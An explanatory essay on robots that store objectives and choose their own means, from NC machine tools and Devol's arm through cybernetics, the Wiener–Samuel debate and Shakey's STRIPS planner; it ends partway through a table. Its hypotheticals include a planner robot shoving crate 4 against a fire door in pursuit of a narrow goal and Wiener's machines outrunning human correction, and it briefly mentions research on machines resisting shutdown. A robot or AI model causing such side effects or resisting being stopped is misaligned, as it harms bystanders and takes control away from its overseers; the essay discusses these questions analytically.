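# Robots that store an objective and choose their own means: how they work and in what sense they are more than tools

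## Stored motions and stored objectives

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other objects under the control of a program. Many factory robots run on stored motions, a fixed list of movements or timed commands that they carry out whatever the result. Other robots run on a stored objective, a description of the result they are to bring about, and must find their own means of achieving it. Engineers have built both kinds since the middle of the twentieth century. The second kind started a long dispute about whose purpose such a machine pursues, whether its owner can stop it, and who is responsible for what it does.

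The field's standard vocabulary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both wordings. ISO suggests judging the degree of autonomy by the quality of the machine's decisions and by its independence from people. Neither definition mentions an objective, so the term "robot" can cover machines that repeat movements as well as machines that choose them.

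Older definitions of robots were closer to stored motions. Design Quarterly's *Robots* (1983) reported that the Robot Institute of America, a trade body, based its definition on "variable programmed motions". ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1994) defined an industrial robot without using the word autonomy. ISO's draft *Robots and robotic devices — Vocabulary* (2010) defined autonomy, but required only that the machine control its movement and communication without human intervention. Sensing was added to the definition later.

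### The machine tool and the taught arm

The clearest example of stored motions is the numerically controlled machine tool, such as a milling machine in which coded numbers guide the cutter instead of a machinist's hands. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1952 that the idea worked. J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the laboratory responsible, explained the process in a television programme from MIT (1959). Holes in a paper tape encode the numbers, and an electronic unit reads them and generates electrical signals. These signals operate servomechanisms, motors that correct their own position, which move the tool. Ten feet of tape could run the first machine for about an hour, according to a Scientific American article quoted in Make's *Punch Tape Programmable Metal Mill from 1952*.

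In this process, the engineering drawing describes the wanted result, but that description never reaches the machine. In the example that MIT broadcast, the drawing showed a cam, a part with a curved upper edge of four-inch radius. A programmer restated the shape and the tool's route in APT, a programming language close to English. A computer then replaced each curve with short straight cuts, accurate to a hundredth of an inch, and produced a tape of tool movements. The mill can use that tape to make the cam any number of times, but it cannot detect that it has failed to make one, because its servomechanisms measure the tool's position and nothing measures the metal. If the operator forgets to load a blank, the cutter makes the same movements in the air. The operator even had to check on dials that the tool had returned to its starting point.

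The first factory robot applied the same principle to lifting and carrying. *Programmed article transfer*, a patent that George Devol filed in 1954, describes a machine that unloads cartons from pallets and stores its movements in a series of slots on a magnetic drum. To teach the machine, a person uses manual controls to move its head over a carton, down to grip it, up, across to the conveyor, and down to release it. At each point, the drum records the head's position in one slot, together with any command to the gripper. When the machine runs by itself, a sensor that travels with the head reads its position from a row of notched iron strips. The drive moves the head until that reading matches the code in the first slot, and the machine then does the same for each later slot in order. The arm that grew out of this patent, the Unimate, began lifting aluminium parts in a General Motors plant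 in 1961 (Hans Moravec, *robotics*, 2003).

Matching the head's position to a code is a form of feedback, which means measuring the gap between the present state and the wanted state and using it to correct the next action. A homing torpedo follows a moving ship by the same principle, but Devol's machine measures how far its head is from a recorded point, whether or not a carton is there. ISO calls a sensor that measures the robot's own internal state proprioceptive and one that measures its surroundings exteroceptive. Devol did describe one exception, a warehouse version whose head reads a magnetic code on the carton and compares it with the order. This reading would also have revealed a missing carton, but the patent describes it as an extra.

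Most industrial robots still sensed little of their surroundings thirty years later. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1983), a survey of the field, described the taught program as a sequence of joint positions, some with signals to a gripper or welding gun, and no loops, conditionals or computation. This is enough for spot welding or spray painting if somebody has removed the uncertainty beforehand, and factories spent heavily on doing so. Feeders delivered each part to a known place, and special fixtures absorbed small errors. As a result, such a line could barely respond when the product changed.

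### Crate 7 and dock B

Suppose crate 7 stands on a marked spot in a warehouse and has to go to dock B, a few metres away. A taught arm that reaches both places can move it, and so can a mobile robot with a gripper whose only instruction is that crate 7 must end up at dock B. Overnight, somebody pushes the crate 30 cm to one side.

In the morning the arm swings to the recorded point, lowers its gripper and closes it, but nothing is there to grip. It moves the empty gripper to dock B, opens it and begins the next cycle. The arm checks only whether each position matches its code, and every position has matched, so it detects no error.

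The mobile robot needs more equipment. Its world model is an internal description of its surroundings and of how its actions change them. Part of this model is a map, which ISO calls an environment model. The rest consists of facts about action, such as that a crate inside the closed gripper travels with the robot. The robot also has a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the objective. The first plan might be to drive to the marked spot, grip the crate, drive to dock B and let go. At the marked spot, the camera detects only bare floor, then detects crate 7 a short way off. The software corrects the map, the planner searches again from the corrected state, and the robot drives to the crate by a slightly different route.

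A little geometry shows where the two machines part. Write *c* for the position of the crate and *r* for the offset from the crate to the place where the gripper should close. The gripper has to go to

*g* = *c* + *r*.

The person who taught the arm found *g* once, by eye, and the arm stores that value. The mobile robot stores *r*, then measures *c* and computes *g* each time. If *c* shifts by 30 cm, the computed *g* shifts with it, but the recorded *g* stays the same. Lozano-Perez gives the full version, which also handles a rotated crate. The program represents each position and orientation as a 4 × 4 matrix and multiplies three of these matrices: the camera relative to the room, the object relative to the camera, and the grasp relative to the object.

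A program can measure *c* without having an objective, by taking a reading from a sensor and still prescribing every step. By 1983 there were many such designs. Lozano-Perez describes an arm from the Swedish firm ASEA that lowered its closed fingers until they touched the top of a part and measured its next movements from that point, so that the parts could differ in height. Other programs compared the opening of the fingers after a grasp with the expected opening, since a mismatch meant that the part was missing or was a different part. Checks like these made up most of the statements in many robot programs. A taught arm with a finger check would have caught the error with crate 7. But the programmer has to anticipate each failure and write a response to it, and more can go wrong in a warehouse than a programmer will list.

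With a stored objective, one procedure covers cases that nobody listed, as long as the sensors can detect them and the world model can represent them. The robot compares the present state with the objective and plans from there. It can therefore handle a forklift parked in the aisle, a crate that slips out of the gripper halfway, or a morning when a colleague has already taken crate 7 to dock B. In that last case the planner returns an empty plan and the robot stays where it is, while the arm would go through its whole cycle. Behaviour is goal-directed when it changes with circumstances in ways that still lead to the same result, so the mobile robot's behaviour is goal-directed and the arm's is not. The mobile robot can still fail without detecting it. For example, if the camera reads the label on crate 1 as a 7, the robot delivers the wrong crate and registers success.

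Lozano-Perez used the term task-level programming for instructions of this sort, which specify goals for the positions of objects but not the robot's motions. In 1983 the method was still confined to the laboratory because it required a complete geometric model of the robot and its surroundings. By contrast, Moravec reports that a driverless cart was already pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina in 1954, and that carts of this type commonly follow signal wires in the floor. Such a cart is mobile, but its route is as fixed as the path of the taught arm.

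A robot can also cope with the displaced crate without planning, by following a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. An engineer can write the policy, or a learning program can arrive at it. A crude policy for the crate would be: if the gripper is empty, drive towards crate 7; if it holds crate 7, drive towards dock B; at dock B, let go. An observer watching it work could hardly tell this robot from the one with the planner, yet its memory may contain no separate description of the result. The engineer had the result in mind and wrote a rule that tends to produce it.

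### Four questions that place a machine

Four questions are enough to place any machine between a hammer and the mobile robot. The answers for four familiar cases are these.

| | What does it store? | Who selects the means? | What does it sense of the result? | Who can change or cancel the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Nothing | The person holding it | Nothing | The person holding it, whose objective it is |
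| Thermostat | A target temperature | Its designer, almost entirely; it only switches the heating on or off | The room temperature, which is the result itself | Anyone who can reach the dial |
| Taught arm | Positions and gripper commands | The person who taught it | Nothing; it senses only its own position | The operator can stop it; a new objective means teaching it again |
| Mobile robot | "Crate 7 at dock B" | Its planner, from the actions its engineers supplied | Where crate 7 is, as far as the camera and the map are right | Whoever has authority to give it instructions, if its software accepts them in mid-task |

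The thermostat stores a description of a result and senses that result, so on two of the four questions it is closer to the mobile robot than the arm is, although the arm is far more elaborate. But the thermostat has no room to choose how to achieve the result. Storing an objective and choosing the means are therefore separate properties, and the second is a matter of degree.

ISO defines the operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot's intended operation, and the 2025 draft adds changing parameters and programs to that role. The taught arm has only a motion to stop, but the mobile robot also has an objective, and a person can stop one without affecting the other. ISO's "protective stop", for instance, ends the movement for safety but keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart. If that logic includes the objective, the robot will set off for dock B again when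 it restarts. The person doesn't always have priority, either. In the semi-autonomous mode that the 2025 draft describes, a person's steering can override the program, and the program can override the person to avoid a collision.

### Three senses of "not a mere tool"

People who say that a robot is not a mere tool may mean different things. The engineering claim is that the robot chooses how to pursue its objective. The control claim is that nobody can foresee all of its choices and that some may go against its owner's wishes. The moral and legal claim is that the robot itself might bear duties or blame. The engineering claim does not by itself imply the other two.

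The crate robot is more than a tool in the engineering sense as soon as its planner picks the route. Whether it is more than a tool in the control sense depends on its options and on how much of what the owner cares about is included in the objective. In a bare hall with two aisles, the owner can list every possible route in advance and won't be surprised when the robot takes the shorter one. If the same planner can also push obstacles aside, it may clear its path by shoving crate 4 against a fire door, because the objective covers only crate 7. The robot would have followed its instruction without malfunctioning. A taught arm can also do damage, but anyone could have inspected its path the day before.

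Blaming a robot requires more than showing that it chose its own means. A navigation program selects a route, but a driver it leads into a field may complain about the program or its maker without thinking that the program did wrong. To blame the robot for the fire door, one would have to believe something more, perhaps that it understood what a fire door is for or could answer for its choice. A legislature might also give robots legal duties for convenience. Neither having a planner nor being unpredictable is enough to establish blame or legal duties. When a horse bolts against its rider's wishes, the injured party sues the owner.

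## 1943–1964: purpose built from feedback, and whose purpose it is

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made the first careful attempt to say when a machine pursues a result. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) argued that some machines have purposes in the same observable sense as animals, and that feedback gives them this property. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

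The idea grew out of Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a device that would use an aircraft's track to forecast its position when a shell arrived. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but left Wiener thinking about systems that act to reduce the gap between their present state and an intended one.

Machines that do this existed long before 1943. The examples in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, begin with a water clock in Alexandria in the third century BC and include James Watt's 1788 steam engine governor. In Watt's device, two metal balls spin around a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. The new step in 1943 was to apply one analysis to servomechanisms, cats and people.

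### The torpedo, the clock and the gun

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, ignoring its internal construction. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions.

The first division is between active behaviour, for which the object itself supplies the energy, and passive behaviour, for which the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. A bird's soaring also counts as passive, because the bird steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

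Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and purposeless otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The three men admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but defended the idea by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses the result, a glass at the mouth, and not which muscles contract in what order. They were describing the difference between a stored objective and stored motions in the human arm, eleven years before George Devol filed his patent for a mechanical arm.

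Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that every machine is purposeful because somebody made it for something. A roulette wheel is built to be purposeless. A clock has a designer with a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but its hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it works just as well when somebody fires it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues did call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". Its steering depends on where the target is, so nobody can explain why it turned left without mentioning the target.

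The essay further divides purposeful behaviour according to whether it uses feedback. Engineers also used "feedback" for amplifiers that return part of their output to strengthen the input, but the essay uses the word only for correction by the remaining error, which engineers call negative feedback. A snake striking at a frog shows purpose without feedback during the strike, which ends before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The essay's mechanical example is a device that somebody has set to hit a light that it cannot sense.

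The last division separates behaviour that predicts from behaviour that does not. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it. A bloodhound follows a trail in the same way, because it cannot tell from the scent where the quarry will be next. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

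"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserved the word "teleological", meaning directed to an end, for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback. Scientists had distrusted the word because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback removes that difficulty because a target-seeking torpedo turns in response to its current error, without any influence from the future collision.

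### Twenty degrees off course

A small calculation shows what feedback adds. Suppose a torpedo is running straight ahead and its target lies 20 degrees to the right. At each correction it turns far enough to remove half of the error. If *e*ₙ is the error after *n* corrections and *k* is the share of the error that each turn removes, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) × *e*ₙ,

with *k* = ½. After three corrections the target ship changes its position, and its bearing moves another 12 degrees to the right. A second torpedo has no sensor. Before launch, somebody set it to turn 20 degrees to the right and then run straight. The table ignores the changes in bearing that come from the torpedoes' own travel.

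| | Bearing of target | Homing torpedo: heading | Homing torpedo: error | Preset torpedo: heading | Preset torpedo: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20° | 0° | 20° | 0° | 20° |
| First correction | 20° | 10° | 10° | 20° | 0° |
| Second correction | 20° | 15° | 5° | 20° | 0° |
| Third correction | 20° | 17.5° | 2.5° | 20° | 0° |
| Target moves | 32° | 17.5° | 14.5° | 20° | 12° |
| Fourth correction | 32° | 24.8° | 7.3° | 20° | 12° |
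| Fifth correction | 32° | 28.4° | 3.6° | 20° | 12° |
| Sixth correction | 32° | 30.2° | 1.8° | 20° | 12° |

While the target stays still, the preset torpedo does better, because it is on course after a single turn while the homing torpedo is still correcting. Once the target moves, the preset torpedo remains 12 degrees off course. The homing torpedo applies the same rule to the larger error, with no special instruction for a moving target, and comes within two degrees after three more corrections.

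If the target keeps moving, so that its bearing drifts 4 degrees to the right between corrections, the error settles at 8 degrees, because each turn removes 4 degrees and the drift adds 4 back. A torpedo that also measured the drift could add 4 degrees to every turn, aiming ahead of the target as the cat does with the mouse, and its error would shrink towards zero.

Feedback can also increase an error. If a torpedo turns by two and a half times its error, an error of 20 degrees to the right becomes 30 to the left, then 45 to the right, then 67.5 to the left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compared it with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no difficulty sitting still, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears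 his mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

The preset torpedo shows a weakness in the classification. It resembles both the machine set to hit a light it cannot detect, which Rosenblueth and colleagues counted as purposeful, and an aimed gun, which they did not. They held that attaining a goal requires signals from the goal at some time, as when a snake looks at the frog before it strikes. With the preset torpedo, the signals from the ship reached an officer, who turned them into a number, and only that number reached the torpedo. It seems more natural to credit the purpose to the officer, but a critic could then ask why the same is not true of the homing torpedo, which somebody also built and launched.

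### Taylor, Jonas and the missing goal

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) had made the subject fashionable. He objected first to the definitions. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also objected that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the essay did not define.

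His more serious complaint was that the observer supplies the purpose. Every process ends somewhere, and an observer who needs a final condition can choose that end. A clock that runs down at midnight has reached a final condition at the same time as another event. Anyone who refuses to call this its goal is probably relying on knowledge of what people want from clocks. Devol's arm presents the same difficulty. Its feedback concerns only the position of its head, yet a visitor to the factory would surely say that the arm's purpose was to move cartons.

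Taylor also objected that some goals do not exist or are never reached. A man who searches his house for a key that he left on a train is plainly behaving purposefully, but there is no key in the house for him to reach a correlation with, so the final condition never comes about. A definition that locates purpose in a relation between the searcher and another object does not cover his search.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, opens by remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls drove it instead of a person. If the man dodges and the car swerves after him, a witness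 has the same grounds in both cases for expecting it to swerve again. The argument is hard to resist as a way of predicting the car. It is less convincing as an account of whose purpose the car serves, because a detective who found nobody at the wheel would look for whoever had set the controls.

In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor conceded that he had given no account of purpose himself, and he offered one based on desire and belief. An agent acts purposefully when it wants some future state of affairs and believes that its action will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This account easily handles the case of the lost key, since the man wants the key and believes that it is in the house. Taylor added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out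 what they want. He also pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had defended virtually the same thesis as his opponents' theory in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection in 1952, which *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) sets out. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. If a regulator that links sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, the regulator is one more mechanical part with no purpose of its own. Jonas saw no reason why the torpedo as a whole should then acquire a purpose, so in his view it still serves somebody else's.

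The replacement step is not decisive, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. No single cell in a cat hunts mice. Jonas's case rests more heavily on his view that machines lack need. An animal acts because something matters to it. It must get food from its surroundings or die. Nothing is at stake for a torpedo, which destroys itself when it succeeds. Jonas believed that we recognise need only because we are alive ourselves. Sachs disagrees and thinks biology can explain need through the way an organism's parts and processes maintain one another and so sustain the whole. But he agrees that feedback alone does not amount to need.

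Parts of the 1943 theory hold up well against these objections. An experimenter can check whether a torpedo's behaviour is goal-directed by moving the target and seeing whether the torpedo follows. Experiments can also limit which goals an observer can attribute to the torpedo. If a boat tows a noisemaker past the ship and the torpedo turns after the noisemaker, then it was steering towards sound, whatever the navy intended. The choice of goal is therefore far from arbitrary, although some ambiguity will remain after any finite number of trials. Researchers have tried since 2018 to treat this problem formally.

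The lost key is the more serious objection. It shows that purpose can't be defined by outward relations alone, and the natural repair is to look inside the machine, which the method of 1943 ruled out. Suppose a lorry has taken crate 7 to another town. The mobile robot instructed to bring crate 7 to dock B may still search the warehouse all morning. Its objective is a description in memory rather than a relation to a crate in the building, and the description stays the same whether or not anything fits it. The robot's world model, in which crate 7 is still somewhere in the warehouse, plays part of the role that belief plays in Taylor's account, and the stored objective plays part of the role of desire. Anyone who goes further and says that the robot wants the crate at dock B would have to answer Jonas, whose objection counts against the claim that the robot has a purpose of its own but not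 against the claim that its behaviour is goal-directed.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

By the end of the 1950s Wiener was worried about a more practical question, whether people could keep control of a machine that pursued the purposes they gave it. He raised this at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), attacks the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener thought this was a dangerous mistake, and cited a program that played checkers (draughts) as evidence.

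Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the program. Wiener returned to the subject in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he explains how such a player works. The machine scores each legal move on a few features, such as the squares it commands, the freedom of movement it keeps and the number of pieces. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights are fixed, a trick that beats the machine once will always beat it. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have given higher scores to the positions that occurred in games it won.

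Wiener mentions weights of 10, 3 and 2 for command, mobility and pieces, and 9, 4 and 4 as an alternative. Suppose one move gains two points of command and nothing else, while another gains one point of command, one of mobility and two pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 20 and 17, so the machine chooses the first. With the second set, they score 18 and 21, so it chooses the second. The record of its games changed the weights, and therefore its choice of move, without anyone telling it to change its style.

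Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The evidence for this was limited, because Samuel's checkers machine used only a fixed list of features and played the endgame clumsily. Wiener later added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and learned to beat the machine after some instruction and practice. Still, the machine won rather consistently for a considerable period.

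A machine that surprises its maker at checkers does no harm. Wiener saw danger in machines that combined surprise with speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to act. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful, just as working brakes don't help a driver who sees a wall too late.

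Wiener applied the 1943 theory to the person in charge. He argued that human supervision is itself a feedback process, so a supervisor needs timely information as much as the power to intervene. He compared a supervisor without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about their position.

The torpedo example shows how much delay can matter. Suppose the torpedo again turns by half the measured error at each step, but every measurement is three steps old. If it starts 20 degrees off course to one side, it swings to 25 degrees off on the other, then back to 30, and the swings keep growing. With fresh measurements, the same rule brought it smoothly onto its target.

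In Wiener's two best-known illustrations, someone discovers a problem too late. In the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In the other illustration, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but its program doesn't take into account whether anyone wants the bottles.

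In these stories, serious harm requires both a badly chosen objective and an owner who fails to stop the machine in time. A bad objective does little harm if the owner can see the stock piling up and halt the line the same day, and he may not need to halt it at all if the objective includes everything he cares about. Wiener likewise concluded that when people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He worried that people might not know when to turn the machine off. He did not suppose that it would resist, a possibility that researchers began to calculate in 2016.

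Wiener expected the choice of purpose to be hardest where the stakes were highest. He thought learning machines might direct a nuclear war, and since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. A machine trained this way might win on points by a policy that destroyed the country it was defending. In his later book, Wiener explained that a machine can learn any task that has a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, because even a child can tell who has won. A country's interests have none, so somebody must invent a substitute.

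What people want from such machines also conflicts with what they fear. Wiener compared this conflict to slavery, which he condemned as cruel and thought self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but wholly obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined clever Greek slaves managing their duller Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than the bottle factory, since the Greek slaves had interests of their own and a machine need not have any. But part of it applies to machines, because an assistant is useful for finding methods its employer would not have thought of, and an employer who insists on approving every method beforehand gives up much of that help.

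### Samuel's answer

Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that Wiener's fairy tales apply to machines. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "it does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and that any intentions it seems to show are those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

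His checkers program fits this description quite well. Samuel set winning as the aim, chose the features for the machine to score and wrote the procedure that adjusted the weights. If the program came to weight captures above control of the board, that was a result of his rules and the games it had played. But the games were not all Samuel's doing. As Wiener observed, a learning player picks up part of its style from its opponents, and some of these were people who had never programmed the machine.

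Wiener answered in *God and Golem* that it was true "in one sense" that the designer had built all the machine's intelligence into it, but this did not mean he had foreseen all its new habits. If he had, he "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation". But losing to a machine does not by itself show that its conduct was unforeseen, since a pocket calculator beats its designer at multiplication without surprising anyone. Samuel's defeats show only that, although he knew the rules that produced each move, he could not work out their consequences fast enough to win. That is enough to support Wiener's warning, which was about people who cannot work out the consequences in time.

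So Samuel can be right about where a machine's intentions come from and Wiener right about what its maker can foresee. A complete list of the program's instructions and past games would explain every move it made, but Samuel might still have been unable to predict those moves.

Samuel seems to have thought that anyone who rejected his view had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Wiener's argument depended on neither belief. He never claimed that the checkers player had a will, and the bottle factory ruins its owner without one. He did lean somewhat towards the second belief, since he wrote that intelligence and imagination also limit a human player's choices, and that these limits were not essentially different in kind from the machine's. But his argument about speed would hold even if humans had free will and machines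 had none.

Samuel also concedes more than his tone suggests when he uses the phrase "subsidiary intentions". If the machine derives an intention for itself, the programmer did not have to form it. In the warehouse, people supply the objective for crate 7, and the machine's planner chooses the turns and pushes that serve it. Samuel could fairly insist that the planner chooses them by rules that people wrote, but a step can follow from those rules without those people approving of it. When the robot shoves crate 4 against a fire door, that movement is a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, though nobody at the warehouse wanted it.

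Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) opened *Artificial Intelligence* by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s about automatic machinery. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed but accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

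The passage that Samuel most approved of in the early paper says that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any independent will. Wiener does not seem to have abandoned this view by 1960. In his examples, the mistakes are still human. The owner of the bottle factory set a foolish target, and the apprentice started a broom that he did not know how to stop. Wiener added that a machine can carry out a foolish instruction faster than anyone can notice the mistake.

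Twenty years without a catastrophe was some evidence for Samuel's position, but his own account of those years weakens it. Computers had done better than Wiener expected at handling information and worse at running factories. Samuel blamed the slow progress in factories on the difficulty of connecting a computer to the real world, especially through vision. He said people had barely understood the role of vision in even the most menial factory work. Automatic factories were still to come in 1981, so people had little experience with the machines that worried Wiener, which act on their surroundings before a person can intervene.

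## 1966–1972: Shakey, a robot that plans from a goal

Samuel thought that the hard part of automation was connecting a computer to the physical world. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California began trying this in 1966. They built a wheeled robot, about the size of a small refrigerator, that could push boxes from room to room, and named it Shakey because its television camera shook when it moved. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, it was the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings.

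Shakey was probably also the first robot to store its objective as an explicit statement, separate from any list of actions. A homing torpedo's objective exists only in the way its sensor controls its rudder, so changing the objective means rebuilding the torpedo. Shakey's operators could give it a new objective by typing a sentence on a teletype, without changing the robot or its programs.

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for much of the work. Peter Hart, one of the team, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone* that Shakey was supposed to be an "automaton for reconnaissance". His colleague Nils Nilsson remembered that somebody had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks.

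### Finding a difference and reducing it

Shakey's planner took its main method, means-ends analysis, from the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon (1961) presented GPS as a program that simulates human thought. GPS compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the conditions for that action do not yet hold, GPS makes them a new goal and repeats the process.

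Someone who wants to hang a picture might reason backward from that goal. The wall has no nail in it, driving one in takes a hammer, and the hammer is in the garage, so the first step is to walk to the garage. The walk doesn't bring the picture any closer to the wall, and it makes sense only because of the reasoning that led to it from the goal.

A planner could instead work forwards, trying every possible action from the present state, then every possible action from each result, until a result satisfies the goal. If ten actions are possible at each point, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a note they wrote while still programming Shakey's planner, rejected this method as impractical for a robot with many possible actions. Means-ends analysis can also reach dead ends, because several actions may reduce the same difference, but it skips most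 of the actions that are irrelevant to the goal.

### From wheel pulses to plans

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson 1984), which reprints parts of the project's technical reports, describes a system with five levels. The lowest level is the vehicle. It has two motors, one for each drive wheel, and each electrical pulse moves the wheel's rim 1/32 of an inch. A movable head carries the camera and a range-finder, and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers stick out around the body. Shakey has a bar for pushing but no arm, because the engineers expected even a simple vehicle to pose hard enough problems. Radio links connect it to a stationary computer that does nearly all the computing.

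The next level consists of low-level actions such as ROLL, TURN, PAN and TILT. This level converts an order to roll three feet into 1,152 pulses. It also has reflexes. The robot stops rolling when a whisker touches something, and it backs six inches away from anything too heavy to push. Higher-level programs can switch off the whisker reflex, and must do so whenever the robot pushes a box, but they cannot switch off the reflex to back away.

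Intermediate-level actions are routines that combine these movements into skills such as going through a doorway. To push a box, the robot plans a path around any obstacles, drives to the far side of the box, rolls forward until a whisker touches it, switches off the whisker reflex and keeps rolling. To handle small failures, each routine checks a list of conditions in order, starting with the one that means success, and performs the action paired with the first condition that is true. It normally tries the same action no more than three times before returning control to the level above.

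The planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), sits above these routines, along with PLANEX, the program that carries out its plans. STRIPS selects skills from a list that the engineers supplied and never deals with wheel pulses. Each skill then works out its own route or angle, so Shakey's choice of means is spread over several programs.

The programs share one world model, a collection of statements in a formal logic called predicate calculus. For example, INROOM(BOX1,R2) means that BOX1 is in room R2. In one set of experiments the model began with 170 statements about rooms, doors, walls, boxes and the robot itself. It included an estimate of the error in the robot's position, and the software increased this estimate after every movement. When it grew too large, the robot photographed a landmark such as a door frame, and a program used the picture to correct the position.

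### What a STRIPS problem contains

A STRIPS problem has an initial state, a goal formula and a set of operators. The initial state is the world model at the moment of planning. The goal formula is a statement that should become true. An operator is a description of one of the robot's skills, which STRIPS uses for planning without moving the robot. It has these parts:

- The precondition is what must be true before the robot can use the skill.
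- The delete list contains the statements that may stop being true when the robot uses it.
- The add list contains the statements that become true.

If *M* is the world model before the action and the precondition follows from *M*, then the model after the action is

*M*′ = (*M* − *D*) ∪ *A*,

where *D* is the set of statements in *M* that match the delete list and *A* is the set on the add list. In words, STRIPS copies the model, crosses out what the action may have made false and writes in what it has made true. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a model from which the goal formula follows.

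Nobody has to tell the robot which object to use. The goal formula in the example below is

(∃*x*)[BOX(*x*) ∧ INROOM(*x*,R1)],

which means that there is some *x* such that *x* is a box and *x* is in room R1. Any box will do, and if there is already one in R1, the plan is empty. A formula can also describe something that does not exist, like the key that Taylor's man was looking for in his house. STRIPS would then find no plan, but the objective would still be in the computer's memory.

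### Fetching a box from the next room

The example comes from *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). The robot is in room R1 and BOX1 is in room R2. Door D1 connects R1 with R2, and door D2 connects R2 with a third room, R3. STRIPS has two operators.

| | GOTHRU(*d*, *r*, *s*) | PUSHTHRU(*b*, *d*, *r*, *s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The robot goes through door *d* from room *r* to room *s* | The robot pushes object *b* through door *d* from room *r* to room *s* |
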